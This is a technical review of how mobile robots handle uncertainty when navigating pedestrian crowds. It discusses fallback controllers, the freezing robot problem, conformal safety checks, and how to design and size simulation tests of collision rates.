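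If a pedestrian approaching a fork is equally likely to go left or right, a robot that swerves early has an even chance of ending up in her way. Slowing down gives her time to show which branch she will take. Swerving can also bring the robot close to someone its sensors have not yet detected. The choice between slowing and swerving therefore depends on whether the uncertainty is mainly about where the person will go or about whether the robot's own policy is reliable.

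### Handing over to ORCA or to an operator

Flögel and colleagues' fallback, ORCA with each person's radius multiplied by 1.5, replaces the unreliable policy and usually keeps the robot moving. It helps most when the policy is the source of the problem and the tracked positions and velocities are still correct. If the tracks are wrong, ORCA uses the same wrong positions to avoid people.

Someone who ignores the robot does none of the avoiding that ORCA assumes they will do. The robot recalculates at every step and can make up for part of this, but it does so late. The larger radius helps only a little, adding 12.5 centimetres for a person with a radius of 0.25 metres. The simulated people in Flögel and colleagues' tests also moved by ORCA, so the fallback was tested with a crowd that behaved as it assumes.

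In a dense crowd, the enlarged radius can leave no room to move. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) reports that a hospital corridor can reach two people per square metre at a shift change. At that density, circles with a radius of 0.25 metres around each person cover 39% of the floor. Making each radius 1.5 times as large raises the coverage to 88% if the circles do not overlap.

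A human operator is too slow for any of these encounters. If the operator needs ten seconds to look at the camera picture and take control, a robot at full speed and a person walking towards it will get 24 metres closer in that time. The robot would also have to withhold most alarms from the operator, because false ones can come many times a minute. Operators are useful after the robot has stopped and cannot find a way forward, for instance when a crowd has settled around it. A waiting robot may block a ramp or a door, so it should first move to a safe waiting place if it can reach one.

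A robot can also speak to pedestrians so that they clear a path, an ability that *L2B* (2020) takes into account. Speaking could get a person who has not noticed the robot to react, which changing speed or direction does not do directly. It would not work on someone wearing headphones, and people would probably start to ignore a robot that called out at every false alarm.

### The freezing robot problem

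Too much caution can stop a robot from making progress. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem. Once a scene becomes complex enough, the planner finds every forward path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres even though a usable path typically exists.

Error bounds meant to make a robot safe can leave it with no path. Suppose a person with a radius of 0.25 metres walks down the middle of a corridor 3 metres wide, towards a robot 0.7 metres wide. With an error bound of 0.3 metres around the person, 1.1 metres of the corridor is blocked and 0.95 metres remains on each side, so the robot fits. If the bound grows to 0.6 metres, only 0.65 metres remains on each side, which is too narrow for the robot. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) uses the term "uncertainty explosion" for the same problem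 in crowds, where the cautious forecasts for several people together block every movement.

Trautman and Krause argue that a planner will freeze, however precise its forecasts, if it ignores how people make room for each other. Researchers before 2010 had tried to make the forecasts more precise with better motion models and artificial limits on the predicted spread. But if three people walk abreast down the corridor, even an exact forecast of where they would go in the robot's absence leaves no gap. Pedestrians get past each other in such cases because everyone moves over a little.

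One proposed model predicts the paths of the robot and the people jointly, so its forecasts include people making room for the robot. On recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, it performed about as well as the pedestrians or better. Another planner remained highly overcautious even after the spread of its predictions was artificially reduced. However, the people in a recording cannot respond to a robot, so this test could not show whether people would make room for one.

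Trautman and Krause's solution lets a robot find more paths by expecting people to make room, but some of those paths are safe only if people do move. That assumption failed for Yao and colleagues' policies among pedestrians who did not react to the robot. One compromise is for the robot to edge towards a gap slowly enough that it can stop and wait to see whether the gap opens. At 0.25 metres per second, it stops within 7 centimetres.

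In *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) count a vehicle creeping across a junction as overcautious, even though it is still moving. They argue that such behaviour appears well before a crowd is dense enough to stop a robot. They cite one experiment in which performance became three times worse between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot froze completely only at 0.55. Yao and colleagues' simulated crowd has 0.14 people per square metre, so it provides little evidence about freezing at either density.

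Sun and colleagues attribute needless dodging and rushing to misjudging how readily people make room. They simulate a robot and a pedestrian approaching a door from opposite sides. The door is wide enough for both. A robot that predicts the pedestrian's path first and then plans around it assumes the pedestrian will leave no room, so it dodges needlessly. A robot that plans both paths together, but assumes the pedestrian is as willing to deviate as in open space, predicts that the pedestrian will rush for the gap and plans to rush too. Both pass through smoothly when the planner lets this willingness change from step to step. Sun and colleagues call their evidence anecdotal because it comes from this one simulated encounter.

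Other approaches learn to predict cooperation during training or avoid the need to predict it. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy among 11 to 16 simulated people in a 3-by-3-metre arena and tested it with up to 21. The policy observes a fixed number of the nearest people plus a few bounded summaries of the crowd, so its input keeps the same form as the crowd grows. The reward penalises closeness less when many people are nearby, so that the penalty doesn't outweigh the incentive to reach the goal. The robot reached its goal in over 99% of episodes, but 14% of episodes included a collision, which is a high rate to accept in exchange for not freezing.

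*HiCrowd* (2026) has the robot follow a stream of people who are already moving its way, so that they open the path for it. The method combines reinforcement learning with model predictive control. In tests with recorded and synthetic crowds, the paper reports much less freezing than with other methods, which got stuck in dense opposing flows. The robot also passed through real pedestrian flows without retraining. The approach depends on there being a suitable stream to follow.

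### Excess caution learned in training

A policy can also learn to be too cautious. Many constrained reinforcement learning methods train a safety critic, a network that estimates the future cost of an action. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure, because an underestimate is dangerous.

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this often raises the estimates everywhere and flattens the differences between them. Suppose passing close to someone has a 40% chance of failure and going wide has a 5% chance. If the critic estimates 95% and 90% instead, both actions seem likely to fail. The policy then gets only a weak signal that going wide is better, and it may learn to do very little.

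One method uses a critic that adds pessimism mainly where it is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. It measures epistemic uncertainty by how much a small change to a training example would alter the network's parameters. The weight on pessimism grows with the logarithm of this measure, and doubles if the action's predicted cost is above the batch average. After each update, the method also moves the critic's estimates for the most uncertain examples towards those for similar examples about which it is confident.

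The table shows average reward and cost for three of the six tasks, in which a simulated car reaches goals or presses buttons among hazards.

| Task | No safety constraint | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | New critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2, reward | 8.74 | 7.54 | 8.65 | 8.84 |
| CarGoal2, cost | 5.36 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1, reward | 6.20 | 5.12 | 5.48 | 6.38 |
| CarButton1, cost | 9.50 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.01 |
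| CarButton2, reward | 7.51 | 2.48 | 6.45 | 7.69 |
| CarButton2, cost | 10.30 | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 |

The new critic earned the highest reward in all three tasks. The study's abstract reports a reduction of about 40% in safety violations, which seems to refer to CarButton1 and is relative to an agent with no safety constraint. In that task, the new critic's cost was 6.01, compared with 5.57 for the conservative critic. The differences between the two critics' costs are small relative to the standard deviations, which are between 1.3 and 3.2 in these tasks. The study lists a threshold of 5 for each task. This is probably the cost limit, and if so, the new critic still exceeded it in all three tasks.

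The evidence for the explanation is clearer than the evidence for the safety gain. In CarGoal2, Bethell and colleagues compared each critic's map of costs with the true one. The error in the map's slopes, which the policy uses to find the safer direction, was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for the ordinary one and 0.10 for their own. None of the tasks involves pedestrians, but the principle should still apply to a robot among people, which has little reason to slow down for an unpredictable person 15 metres away who is walking in the other direction. The principle also suggests that some of the longer trips that Yao and colleagues' robots made under a tighter cost limit may have been avoidable.

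### Planning first and checking afterwards

*CoCoNav*, from August 2026, tries to keep the robot from freezing by separating the search for a plan from the decision whether the plan is safe enough. Its network forecasts each pedestrian's next 12 positions from the last 8. An adaptive conformal method then sets an error bound for each forecast step.

One bound covers everyone the robot is tracking because it limits a combined score, the square root of the sum of their squared forecast errors. If each forecast is wrong by 0.1 metres, the score is 0.20 metres with 4 people and 0.35 metres with 12. The planner keeps the robot at least the full bound away from each person, so the robot is more cautious around each person in a larger crowd, even when the forecasts are no worse.

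If a planner treats these zones as forbidden, large bounds can leave it without any solution. *CoCoNav*'s planner instead adds a penalty for entering them, so it always has a route to propose. The route then has to pass a separate check. At each of the 12 steps and for each tracked person, the condition is

forecast gap ≥ required clearance + error bound + small reserve

For example, with a required clearance of 0.1 metres, a bound of 0.3 metres and a reserve of 0.05 metres, the forecast gap must be at least 0.45 metres.

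If the route fails, the program applies the same check to a library of prepared manoeuvres, which hold, slow down, or brake either straight ahead or in a turn. It picks the passing manoeuvre with the best combination of safety margin, speed and smoothness. If none passes, the robot brakes as hard as its acceleration limit allows. The program checks this manoeuvre too and, if it also fails, records that the robot had no certified action at that moment. In every case, the robot executes only the first command and then plans again.

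This answers part of the dispute about slowing, because the robot checks several manoeuvres against the same forecasts instead of following a fixed rule to slow, stop or turn. In the crossing example above, such a check would reject stopping 0.33 metres short of the woman's line. Passing the check now does not guarantee that any manoeuvre will pass at the next step, whereas Bastani's shield does guarantee this under its stronger assumptions.

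### What the bound allows

*CoCoNav* comes with a limit on how often the robot is closer to someone than the required clearance. Over T steps,

share of steps too close ≤ δ + r + B + N

The first term, δ, is the target miss rate for the error bounds. B is the share of steps in which the tracker was missing a relevant pedestrian. N is the share in which the robot had no certified action. The remaining term, r, allows for the time the adaptive method needs to bring the miss rate to its target. For all but the smallest T it equals

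r = (π/2) × C / ln T + 3/T

C sets how large the surplus of misses can grow before the method makes the error bound infinite. *CoCoNav* gives no value for C or δ, so the table uses two assumed values of C. The times assume ten steps a second, the rate at which the real robot's perception runs.

| Steps | Time | r if C = 1 | r if C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 s | 37.1% | 6.4% |
| 1,000 | 100 s | 23.0% | 2.6% |
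| 10,000 | 17 min | 17.1% | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 28 h | 11.4% | 1.1% |

Because r shrinks roughly as 1/ln T, halving r requires squaring the number of steps, T. With C at 1, reducing r to 1% would take about 10⁶⁸ steps. If δ is 10%, B is 2% and N is 5%, the limit after 1,000 steps is 40%, which would permit very unsafe driving.

A smaller C makes r smaller but can make N larger. In the first 1,000 steps, the error bound becomes infinite after a surplus of about 227 misses if C is 1, but after only 23 if C is 0.1. No manoeuvre can pass the check while the bound is infinite. Lowering C therefore moves the risk from one term of the limit to another.

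The limit is most useful for separating bad forecasts, missed people and moments with no certified action, which need different fixes. A builder can log N on any robot. B is harder to measure because a robot cannot count the people it fails to track, so measuring it requires a simulator or a second set of sensors. *CoCoNav*'s published results include neither figure.

### Results in simulation and on a robot

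The simulated robot crossed a 10-by-10-metre area where people walked towards it, across its path or in all directions. Each setting had ten runs. The table gives the number of runs in which *CoCoNav* reached the goal in time, followed by the number with a collision.

| Crowd | 4 people | 8 people | 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking against the robot | 10, 0 | 9, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Crossing its path | 10, 0 | 8, 0 | 8, 1 |
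| Walking in all directions | 10, 0 | 10, 1 | 8, 0 |

The other methods did much worse in the larger crowds. A planner that reacts to people's current positions collided in every run where eight people walked against it or across its path. An earlier planner with adaptive conformal bounds rarely collided, but when eight people walked against it, it never reached the goal in time and took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for *CoCoNav*. Its bounds sometimes became infinite, which left it without a feasible plan.

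Two collisions in 90 runs is a good result, but each setting was tested only ten times. Even a setting with no collisions is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%. In a separate comparison with eight people walking in all directions, the same method collided in two runs out of ten instead of one. The densest crowd had 0.12 people per square metre, below the range where Sun and colleagues place the first serious loss of performance.

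That comparison also tested the parts of the method separately. Trips averaged 46.8 seconds when the zones were treated as almost forbidden, 26.8 seconds with the soft penalty and no check, and 28.8 seconds with the full method. Adding the check raised the average closest distance from 0.52 to 0.56 metres, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in ten runs. The experiment therefore supports soft planning more strongly than checking afterwards. A simpler version of the adaptive bound, without the accumulated surplus of misses, had the same success and collision rates as the full version and took 29.5 seconds.

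The researchers also installed the system on a four-legged robot with a laser scanner and a camera. Perception runs ten times a second and the planner fifty times, all on the robot's own computers. They give no collision rates, success rates or number of trials for this robot, so the installation shows that the software can run on a robot but provides little evidence of how safe that robot is. They acknowledge that the error bounds cover only the forecasts, not errors in perception or in the robot's estimate of its own position.

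*CoCoNav* checks routes from a planner rather than a learned policy. The check needs a 12-step route, which model predictive control already produces, whereas a policy outputs a single command. A builder could simulate the policy forward among the forecast pedestrians to get a route, as Strawn and colleagues do for their filter, and then apply the same check and library of manoeuvres. *CoCoNav* does not test this combination, and a policy that often proposed unsafe routes would make the robot rely on its fallbacks far more than the planner did.

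## Testing the system in simulation

Almost every collision rate in this literature comes from simulated crowds, and the same robot can score very well or very badly depending on how the simulated people behave. An assessor should therefore write the test plan before seeing any results. It should specify the pedestrian models used to train the policy, the changes in pedestrian behaviour reserved for the final test, the baselines the policy must beat, the metrics and the number of runs.

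Pohland and colleagues criticise most earlier evaluations for testing each policy with the pedestrian model used to train it, and for usually reporting only averages, which reveal little about difficult situations. To test how a policy handles unfamiliar behaviour, an assessor has to withhold some simulated crowds until the builder has fixed every threshold, penalty weight and cost limit. If the builder adjusts a setting after seeing results from those crowds, the crowds have become part of the tuning, and the next test needs new ones.

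### People who avoid the robot and people who ignore it

Yao and colleagues trained some policies among simulated people who avoid the robot and others among people who ignore it, then tested all of them in both kinds of crowd. The table lists the collision rates.

| Trained among | Tested with people who avoid the robot | Tested with people who ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| People who avoid the robot | 0.93% | 49.52% |
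| People who ignore it | 0.08% | 2.93% |

The policies with the 49.52% collision rate reached their goal in the other 50.48% of episodes, so no episode timed out. The policies kept driving and hit people who did not move aside.

In tests among simulated people who ignore the robot, the choice of training crowd changed the collision rate by 46.6 percentage points, while adding the uncertainty estimate and the cost limit lowered it by only 4.4 points, from 7.33% to 2.93%. The training crowd has such a large effect because its behaviour determines which actions lead to a penalty. If everyone steps aside in training, driving towards a person rarely causes a collision, so the policy is unlikely to learn another response.

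However, Yao and colleagues ran the cross-test only with their full system. Repeating it with the version without the uncertainty estimate would show whether the estimate helped. Without the estimate, the result might have been 50% or 80% instead of 49.52%.

*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino et al., 2023) describes a similar failure with real robots. Symposium participants reported several cases in which robots with a good record around their developers collided with visitors, probably because the developers had learned, without noticing, to keep far enough away.

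Real crowds mix people who step aside for the robot with people who ignore it, and the cross-test does not cover mixtures. If each of the twenty people contributed independently to the 49.52% collision rate, each would cause a collision in about 3.4% of episodes. By this rough calculation, replacing one of twenty people who step aside with one who ignores the robot would raise the collision rate from 0.93% to about 4.3%. Independence is a crude assumption, so the assessor should measure the effect directly, with 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 of the twenty people ignoring the robot.

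A policy trained only among people who ignore the robot never learns that people make room, so it may also wait or take detours unnecessarily. In the cross-test with people who avoid the robot, such a policy still reached its goal in 99.92% of episodes. But Yao and colleagues give no travel times for that test, and their crowd was sparse.

The layout of the training encounters also affects how well a policy performs in other layouts. Flögel and colleagues trained 15 policies with ordinary PPO in each of three layouts and tested every policy for 200 episodes per layout. Policies trained in a staged meeting on a circle reached their goal in 99.8% of episodes there and in 93.3% when people crossed the circle. Policies trained in the crossing reached their goal in 86.1% of crossings but in only 49.6% of staged meetings, mostly because they ran out of time. Adding dropout and a variance that depends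 on the observation raised the 49.6% to 92.9%. The method can therefore matter at least as much as the training conditions, and a test plan should vary both.

### A different crowd is not always harder

Yao and colleagues also tested five existing controllers in the same four crowds as their own system. Two steer the robot by the rules that normally move simulated pedestrians. The MPC planner includes uncertainty in its objective function, and SafeCrowdNav and CrowdNav++ are earlier learned policies. The table gives collision rates.

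| Controller | Training crowd | Social force model | A fifth of people rushing | People in groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social force | 21.44% | 6.72% | 19.12% | 97.44% |
| ORCA | 27.52% | 4.88% | 34.96% | 46.72% |
| MPC | 25.52% | 10.00% | 49.84% | 29.76% |
| SafeCrowdNav | 10.91% | 8.72% | 30.29% | 24.27% |
| CrowdNav++ | 13.81% | 7.52% | 26.67% | 18.13% |

All five controllers and every version of Yao and colleagues' own system collided less often among social-force pedestrians than in the training crowd. These pedestrians are presumably easier to avoid because they turn more gently and keep wider spacing. A low collision rate among them shows that the policy tolerates a new pedestrian model, but not that it can cope with a harder one.

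Yao and colleagues write that all methods performed better in the social-force crowd, but the robot steered by the social force model ran out of time in 81.20% of episodes, up from 62.96%, and reached its goal less often.

An assessor can estimate how hard a crowd is to navigate by running a controller that involves no learning, such as ORCA, whose collision rate ranges from 4.88% in the social-force crowd to 46.72% among groups. One such controller is not enough, because a crowd that is hard for one may not be hard for another. Groups barely changed the MPC planner's collision rate, while rushing people nearly doubled it.

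### Separate tests for separate changes

These differences are also a reason to test each kind of change separately. Yao and colleagues' full system has an average collision rate of 6.5% over the three unfamiliar crowds, but that average does not describe any one of them, and the assessor could lower it by adding another easy crowd. Separate results also help the builder see what to fix, since better tracking helps with sensor faults but not with a person who refuses to step aside.

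| Kind of change | What to alter | What to leave as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted sensors | Noise, delays, missed people, swapped identities | How people move |
| Faster people | Walking and running speeds | Sensors, avoidance rule |
| Groups | Pairs and families who stay close together | Sensors, individual speeds |
| Changed intentions | People who ignore the robot, stop, turn back or approach it | Sensors, normal walking speed |

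Sensor tests should include faults that last, such as a tracker losing one person for a full second. Flögel and colleagues add random noise to each observation, which a robot can reduce by averaging over several observations. Averaging doesn't help when the tracker loses someone, because the robot has no readings of that person during that time.

Each simulated change should be tested at strengths that cover what the robot will meet. Flögel and colleagues multiplied people's preferred speeds, which started between 0.5 and 1 metre per second, by up to eight, so some simulated pedestrians preferred to move at 8 metres per second, a sprint. Results should be reported separately for each speed, because an average over the whole range would show little about how the robot performs around joggers.

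A change of intention tests the policy on something new only if it was absent from training. In Yao and colleagues' simulator, people often switch goals at random, so a random switch would not be new to a policy trained there. People who stand still would be new to a policy trained with ORCA pedestrians, who move all the time. Pohland and colleagues used standing and stopping as unfamiliar behaviours in a small test with a real robot, and their policy kept further from such people than the original policy did. HuNavSim, a simulator in Francis and colleagues' survey, can simulate people who are indifferent, surprised, curious, fearful or aggressive towards the robot.

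After testing each change separately, the assessor can combine them. For example, a running pedestrian and a half-second tracking loss may be far more dangerous together than either is alone.

The encounters also need variety. An open square has no blind corner, so it cannot be used to test what the robot does when someone steps out from behind a wall. Francis and colleagues list common scenarios, including head-on approaches, overtaking, intersections, blind corners, narrow doorways and crowds moving along or across the robot's path. They propose a card for each scenario that describes the space, the robot's task, the intended human behaviour and the criteria for success. The description should be loose enough to allow natural variation, so that a head-on approach still counts as one if the person stops to answer the phone.

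### A baseline that is equally slow

A robot that drives more slowly or keeps further away from everyone may collide less often without using any information about uncertainty. Comparing an uncertainty-aware robot with a faster one therefore cannot show whether general caution or the use of uncertainty reduced collisions. The comparison needs a baseline that ignores uncertainty but takes just as long to reach its goal.

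In the training crowd, Yao and colleagues' full system took 17.5 seconds per trip, and the version without uncertainty took 12.9. Limiting the faster version to about 0.74 metres per second would make the travel times equal if it kept to the same paths. The assessor should adjust this limit in a crowd set aside for tuning, then leave it fixed in the final tests. Readjusting it for each test crowd would use information about that crowd that a real robot would not have.

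A speed limit may be a weak baseline, because a slow robot spends longer among people and can fail to get out of someone's way. The assessor should also build a baseline that keeps a fixed extra distance from everyone, chosen so that its travel time matches the uncertainty-aware robot's. If the uncertainty-aware robot collides less often than both baselines, its uncertainty estimate is probably making it cautious in the right places. Pohland and colleagues' comparison with fixed distances comes closest to this test among the pedestrian studies, but they did not match travel times. Kahn and colleagues used a constant penalty for a similar purpose with fixed obstacles.

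Another check is to shuffle the uncertainty estimates. For example, if the error bounds for two people are 0.2 and 0.6 metres, the baseline swaps them, so the robot is just as cautious overall but towards the wrong person. For an override, the equivalent baseline triggers it equally often but at random moments. If the shuffled version is as safe as the real one, the estimates are adding nothing to safety. A policy that learned to use the estimates in training needs retraining with shuffled ones, because otherwise the comparison also measures the effect of unfamiliar inputs.

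Francis and colleagues recommend a worst-case baseline, such as a planner that drives straight ahead and stops at obstacles. A learned system that cannot beat this baseline in a given crowd has no advantage there. For a best-case baseline, they suggest a human driver or the best existing algorithm. In simulation, a planner that receives every pedestrian's true future path would also be useful, because it shows how many collisions were avoidable given the robot's size and speed.

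### What the common measures hide

A collision rate counts brushing against someone at a relative speed of 0.25 metres per second the same as a head-on collision at 2.34 metres per second, which has about 88 times the energy. Francis and colleagues suggest about twenty measures, including the robot's speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), but speed at impact is not among them. The simulator can log both the relative speed at impact and the robot's own speed at that moment. The robot's own speed shows whether it drove into the person or had already stopped.

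The collision rate also counts an episode only once, however many contacts the robot makes in it. In Pohland and colleagues' test, the original SARL policy made 153 contacts in 26 scenarios, or about six per scenario. A simulator that ends the episode at the first contact cannot record later contacts.

A robot that hardly moves can have few collisions and personal-space violations, so simulation tests also need to measure how often it reaches its goal. Flögel and colleagues tested a PPO variant that collided in 0.10% of crossing episodes and violated people's personal space 11 times, but it ran out of time in the other 99.90%. Their best version collided in 2.43% of episodes and had 77 violations, but it reached its goal in 97.53%.

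Travel times can mislead in a similar way, because Yao and colleagues average them over successful trips only. Among groups of pedestrians, the robot steered by the social force model has the shortest average time, 9.4 seconds, compared with 20.2 for the full system. But it succeeded in only 2.56% of episodes, and those were presumably the easy ones. If every failed episode is counted as the full 50 seconds allowed, the averages become 49.0 seconds for the social force model and 21.9 for the full system. Path lengths do include failed episodes, so a robot that crashes early appears to take a short route.

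Near misses are more frequent than collisions, so they can reveal a difference between two robots sooner. One useful measure is the minimum time to collision, or how soon the robot and a person would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. A robot that needs 1.17 seconds to stop from full speed should rarely let this time fall below that, and the assessor should count the episodes in which it falls below.

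Near-miss measures cannot replace the collision rate, however. In Yao and colleagues' training crowd, the robot steered by ORCA spent the least time in people's future paths, 1.10%, and kept the greatest distance when it intruded, 0.50 metres on average. It also had the highest collision rate of the nine methods. The distance is averaged only over moments of intrusion, and a collision takes up very few time steps, so both figures can look good for a dangerous robot.

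Averages don't show how a system performs in difficult episodes. Pohland and colleagues' full system and the original SARL policy had almost the same average travel time, 1.39 and 1.40 times the fastest possible, but these figures rose to 1.86 and 2.06 in the hardest 5% of episodes. Francis and colleagues recommend histograms for this reason, especially for safety.

Discomfort is the hardest of these effects to measure because simulated people have no feelings to report. Researchers usually measure distance instead, and the result depends on the threshold they choose. A robot that passes someone at 0.6 metres stays outside one common threshold of 0.5 metres but well inside the 1.2 metres often taken as personal space. Jerky movement and sudden changes of direction can also annoy people who are never in danger. Francis and colleagues recommend using such measures in simulation to reject bad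 policies, then surveying real people with a validated questionnaire.

### How many runs

The number of episodes depends on the difference the assessor wants to detect. The table gives the approximate number needed for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Collision rates to tell apart | Episodes per system |
|---|---|
| 3% and 6% | 750 |
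| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 3% and 4% | 5,300 |

Testing both systems with the same starting positions, goals and random seeds usually reduces these numbers because neither gets easier episodes by luck.

Testing each policy for more episodes does not help if training is unpredictable. Among groups of pedestrians, CrowdNav++ collided in 18.13% of episodes on average, but the standard deviation across its three separately trained policies was 15.20 percentage points. The 95% margin of error for an average of three such policies is about plus or minus 38 points, so a builder can infer almost nothing about the next policy from the 18.13%. With 15 policies and the same spread, the margin would be about 8 points. Flögel and colleagues tested 15 policies for 200 episodes each, which is therefore better for comparing training methods than testing three policies for 1,000 episodes each, although both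 total 3,000 episodes.

A company that will install one particular policy should run thousands of episodes with it, because that policy could perform much better or worse than the average of others trained the same way. Retraining creates a new policy, so the company should then repeat the whole test.

Francis and colleagues suggest at least 30 samples as a rule of thumb for trials with a real robot. This may be enough to compare travel times or passing distances, but not collision rates when collisions are rare. A robot that collides in 3% of trials has a 40% chance of completing 30 trials without a collision.

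An assessor might compare the full system, the version without uncertainty and an equally slow baseline in five crowds: the training crowd and four changed versions of it. With five trained policies per system and 1,000 episodes per policy in each crowd, the comparison takes 75,000 episodes. If computing time is short, cutting the episodes per policy is usually better than dropping a crowd or the slow baseline.

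### Recorded crowds and reactive crowds

Some simulators replay the paths of real pedestrians instead of generating them with ORCA or the social force model. SocNavBench, for example, uses well-known recordings from public spaces, and Golchoubian and colleagues' simulator works the same way. The advantage is that the speeds, groups and hesitations are real.

Pedestrians replayed from a recording do not respond to the robot. Someone who would have stepped aside walks straight into it, which makes the robot look more dangerous than it is. Replay also leaves out the collisions that reactions cause, such as when a person and the robot both dodge to the same side. It therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the real collision rate.

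If the robot replaces a person in the recording, the other people's paths still bend around where that person walked. A robot that follows the same route benefits from a gap left for the person, while one that takes another route meets people who seem to ignore it. The assessor can reduce this problem by adding the robot without removing anyone, though this makes the crowd slightly too dense.

Recordings made around a robot do include people's reactions to it. SACSoN, one of the data sets that Francis and colleagues review, has 75 hours of a small robot driving indoors, with about 4,000 interactions with people. However, each person reacted to what that robot did at the time. The recording cannot show how they would have reacted if it had turned left instead of right, and a new policy will often choose different actions.

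Recordings of pedestrians are best for checking path predictors, since a forecast does not change what the recorded person does. They can also supply realistic starting positions, speeds and group sizes for a reactive simulation. Closed-loop tests, in which the robot's actions affect what happens next, require simulated people who can respond to the robot. Running the same policy with recorded people and then with reactive ones shows how much the result depends on those responses.

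### Choosing a simulator and searching for failures

Francis and colleagues compared nine benchmarks in 2023. The four in the table show how differently they treat people.

| Benchmark | Simulated people | Main limitation for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SocNavBench | Replayed recordings | Recorded people do not respond |
| HuNavSim | Social force model with varied reactions to the robot | No baseline policies |
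| DynaBARN | Moving cylinders on paths of varying complexity | Success rate is the only measure provided |
| iGibson | ORCA pedestrians in 15 homes | One pedestrian model |

Only two of the nine, DynaBARN and ArenaBench, covered unusual cases, using varied or random behaviour. The survey is three years old, so a builder should check for later versions and newer simulators. Whichever simulator is used, the assessor should be able to change each person's behaviour separately, switch off people's responses to the robot, repeat an episode exactly and record the speed at contact.

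Random episodes measure how often a robot fails under the simulator's settings, but they are inefficient for finding rare failures. If one episode in 10,000 exposes a fault, an assessor needs about 30,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A program that searches for failures instead uses the result of each episode to choose the next.

For example, the program can control one pedestrian's starting angle, speed and moment of stopping. It runs an episode, records the pedestrian's closest distance to the robot, then changes the settings slightly and runs another. If the distance falls, say from 1.2 metres to 0.8, it continues from the new settings. If the distance rises, it tries another change. It should restart from many different settings, because a single search can get stuck on settings that produce only a harmless close pass. The program can also favour episodes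 with a high impact speed, to look for severe collisions instead of mere contact.

The search needs limits on how people may behave, or it will soon find a pedestrian who sprints at the robot from behind, whom no policy could avoid. The assessor can rerun each collision with the planner that receives everyone's true future path. If that planner avoids the person, a better policy might have done so too, provided it could have detected the danger in time.

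The share of searched episodes that end in a collision should not be reported as the policy's collision rate, because the search program chose those episodes for being dangerous. The share also depends on how good the search is. To compare two policies, the assessor should run a separate search against each, with the same number of episodes, since a situation that makes one policy collide may be harmless to the other.

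The builder can add the failures to the training set or use them to correct a shield, then rerun them after every change to check that old faults have not returned. The builder should also keep some out of training for testing, and search for new failures with the new policy. Otherwise the robot may learn to avoid the exact pedestrians the program found and still hit someone who stops half a second later.

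## Judging what simulation shows about real streets

If a robot completes 1,250 simulated episodes without a collision, the test shows with 95% confidence only that its collision rate is below about 0.24%, or one in 417 episodes. A robot with that rate would have a 5% chance of completing the test without a collision. Successful trips by Yao and colleagues' full system last about 17.5 seconds on average, so 417 of them take about two hours. A robot that passed the test could therefore still collide about four times in an eight-hour working day of continuous trips.

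Yao and colleagues appear to have a real example. They trained three policies among people who ignore the robot. When tested among people who avoid it, the policies collided in an average of 0.08% of episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. With 1,250 episodes per policy, those figures fit only if two policies had no collisions and the third had three. The third policy's rate was 0.24%, the same rate that 1,250 episodes without a collision cannot rule out. Its training differed from the others' only in the random seed.

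The table shows how much collision-free driving a stronger claim requires.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Driving without a collision | Simulated episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one collision in 10 hours | 30 hours | 6,200 |
| Less than one in 100 hours | 300 hours | 62,000 |
| Less than one in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 617,000 |

A simulator can produce the 3,000 hours in the last row in a few days of computing, but a single robot working eight hours a day on a street would need more than a year. If the robot had one collision during that time, the hours required would rise to about 4,700.

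Collisions per hour is also a poor measure for comparing places, because some are more crowded than others. The simulated square has 20 people in it, so 1,250 episodes contain 25,000 people. If the robot hits none of them, the upper limit on its collision rate is about one per 8,300 people. A robot that passes 100 people an hour on a quiet pavement would take 83 hours to pass 8,300. An assessor should report collisions per person encountered as well as per hour.

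Both figures apply only to the simulated crowd, because the calculation assumes the test episodes are random draws from the situations the robot will face later. In the cross-test, policies that rarely hit people who avoid the robot were tested with people who ignore it, and they collided in about half of episodes. No confidence interval calculated from the first crowd would have included the second result. Running more episodes with the same simulated people makes the estimated rate more precise, but that rate may still not apply on the street.

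### What the simulator leaves out

Missed detections are the most serious omission from simulation, because a person whom the robot has not detected raises no uncertainty. Conformal prediction attaches an error bound to each tracked person, so an untracked person has no bound. An ensemble that receives only the list of tracked people gets the same input as in an empty corridor. That input is familiar, so its networks' predictions agree. A shield that checks the robot's route against the same list also misses the person. A simpler layer can still help if it stops the robot for any nearby laser reading, whether or not the detector recognises a person.

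Yao and colleagues took their detector's average precision of 70.3% from its original paper and did not measure it on their own robot. This figure does not mean that the robot misses three people in ten. However, the tracker requires valid detections in more than 90% of a track's scans, so a few misses can lose a person. After two seconds, or 12 scans, it needs at least 11 detections. If the detector had the same chance of finding a person in every scan, independently of the other scans, the tracker would reject 12% of people at a detection rate of 95%, 34% at 90%, and 73% at 80%. Real misses come in clusters, such as when one person walks behind another, so a builder should measure the loss on hand-labelled recordings from the robot's own sensors.

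Yao and colleagues list missed detections and the laser's sensitivity to lighting among their limitations, and plan to add cameras and a faster laser. Cameras can also leave blind spots, as in *HiCrowd*, where the robot's single forward-facing camera could not see pedestrians to its sides or behind it.

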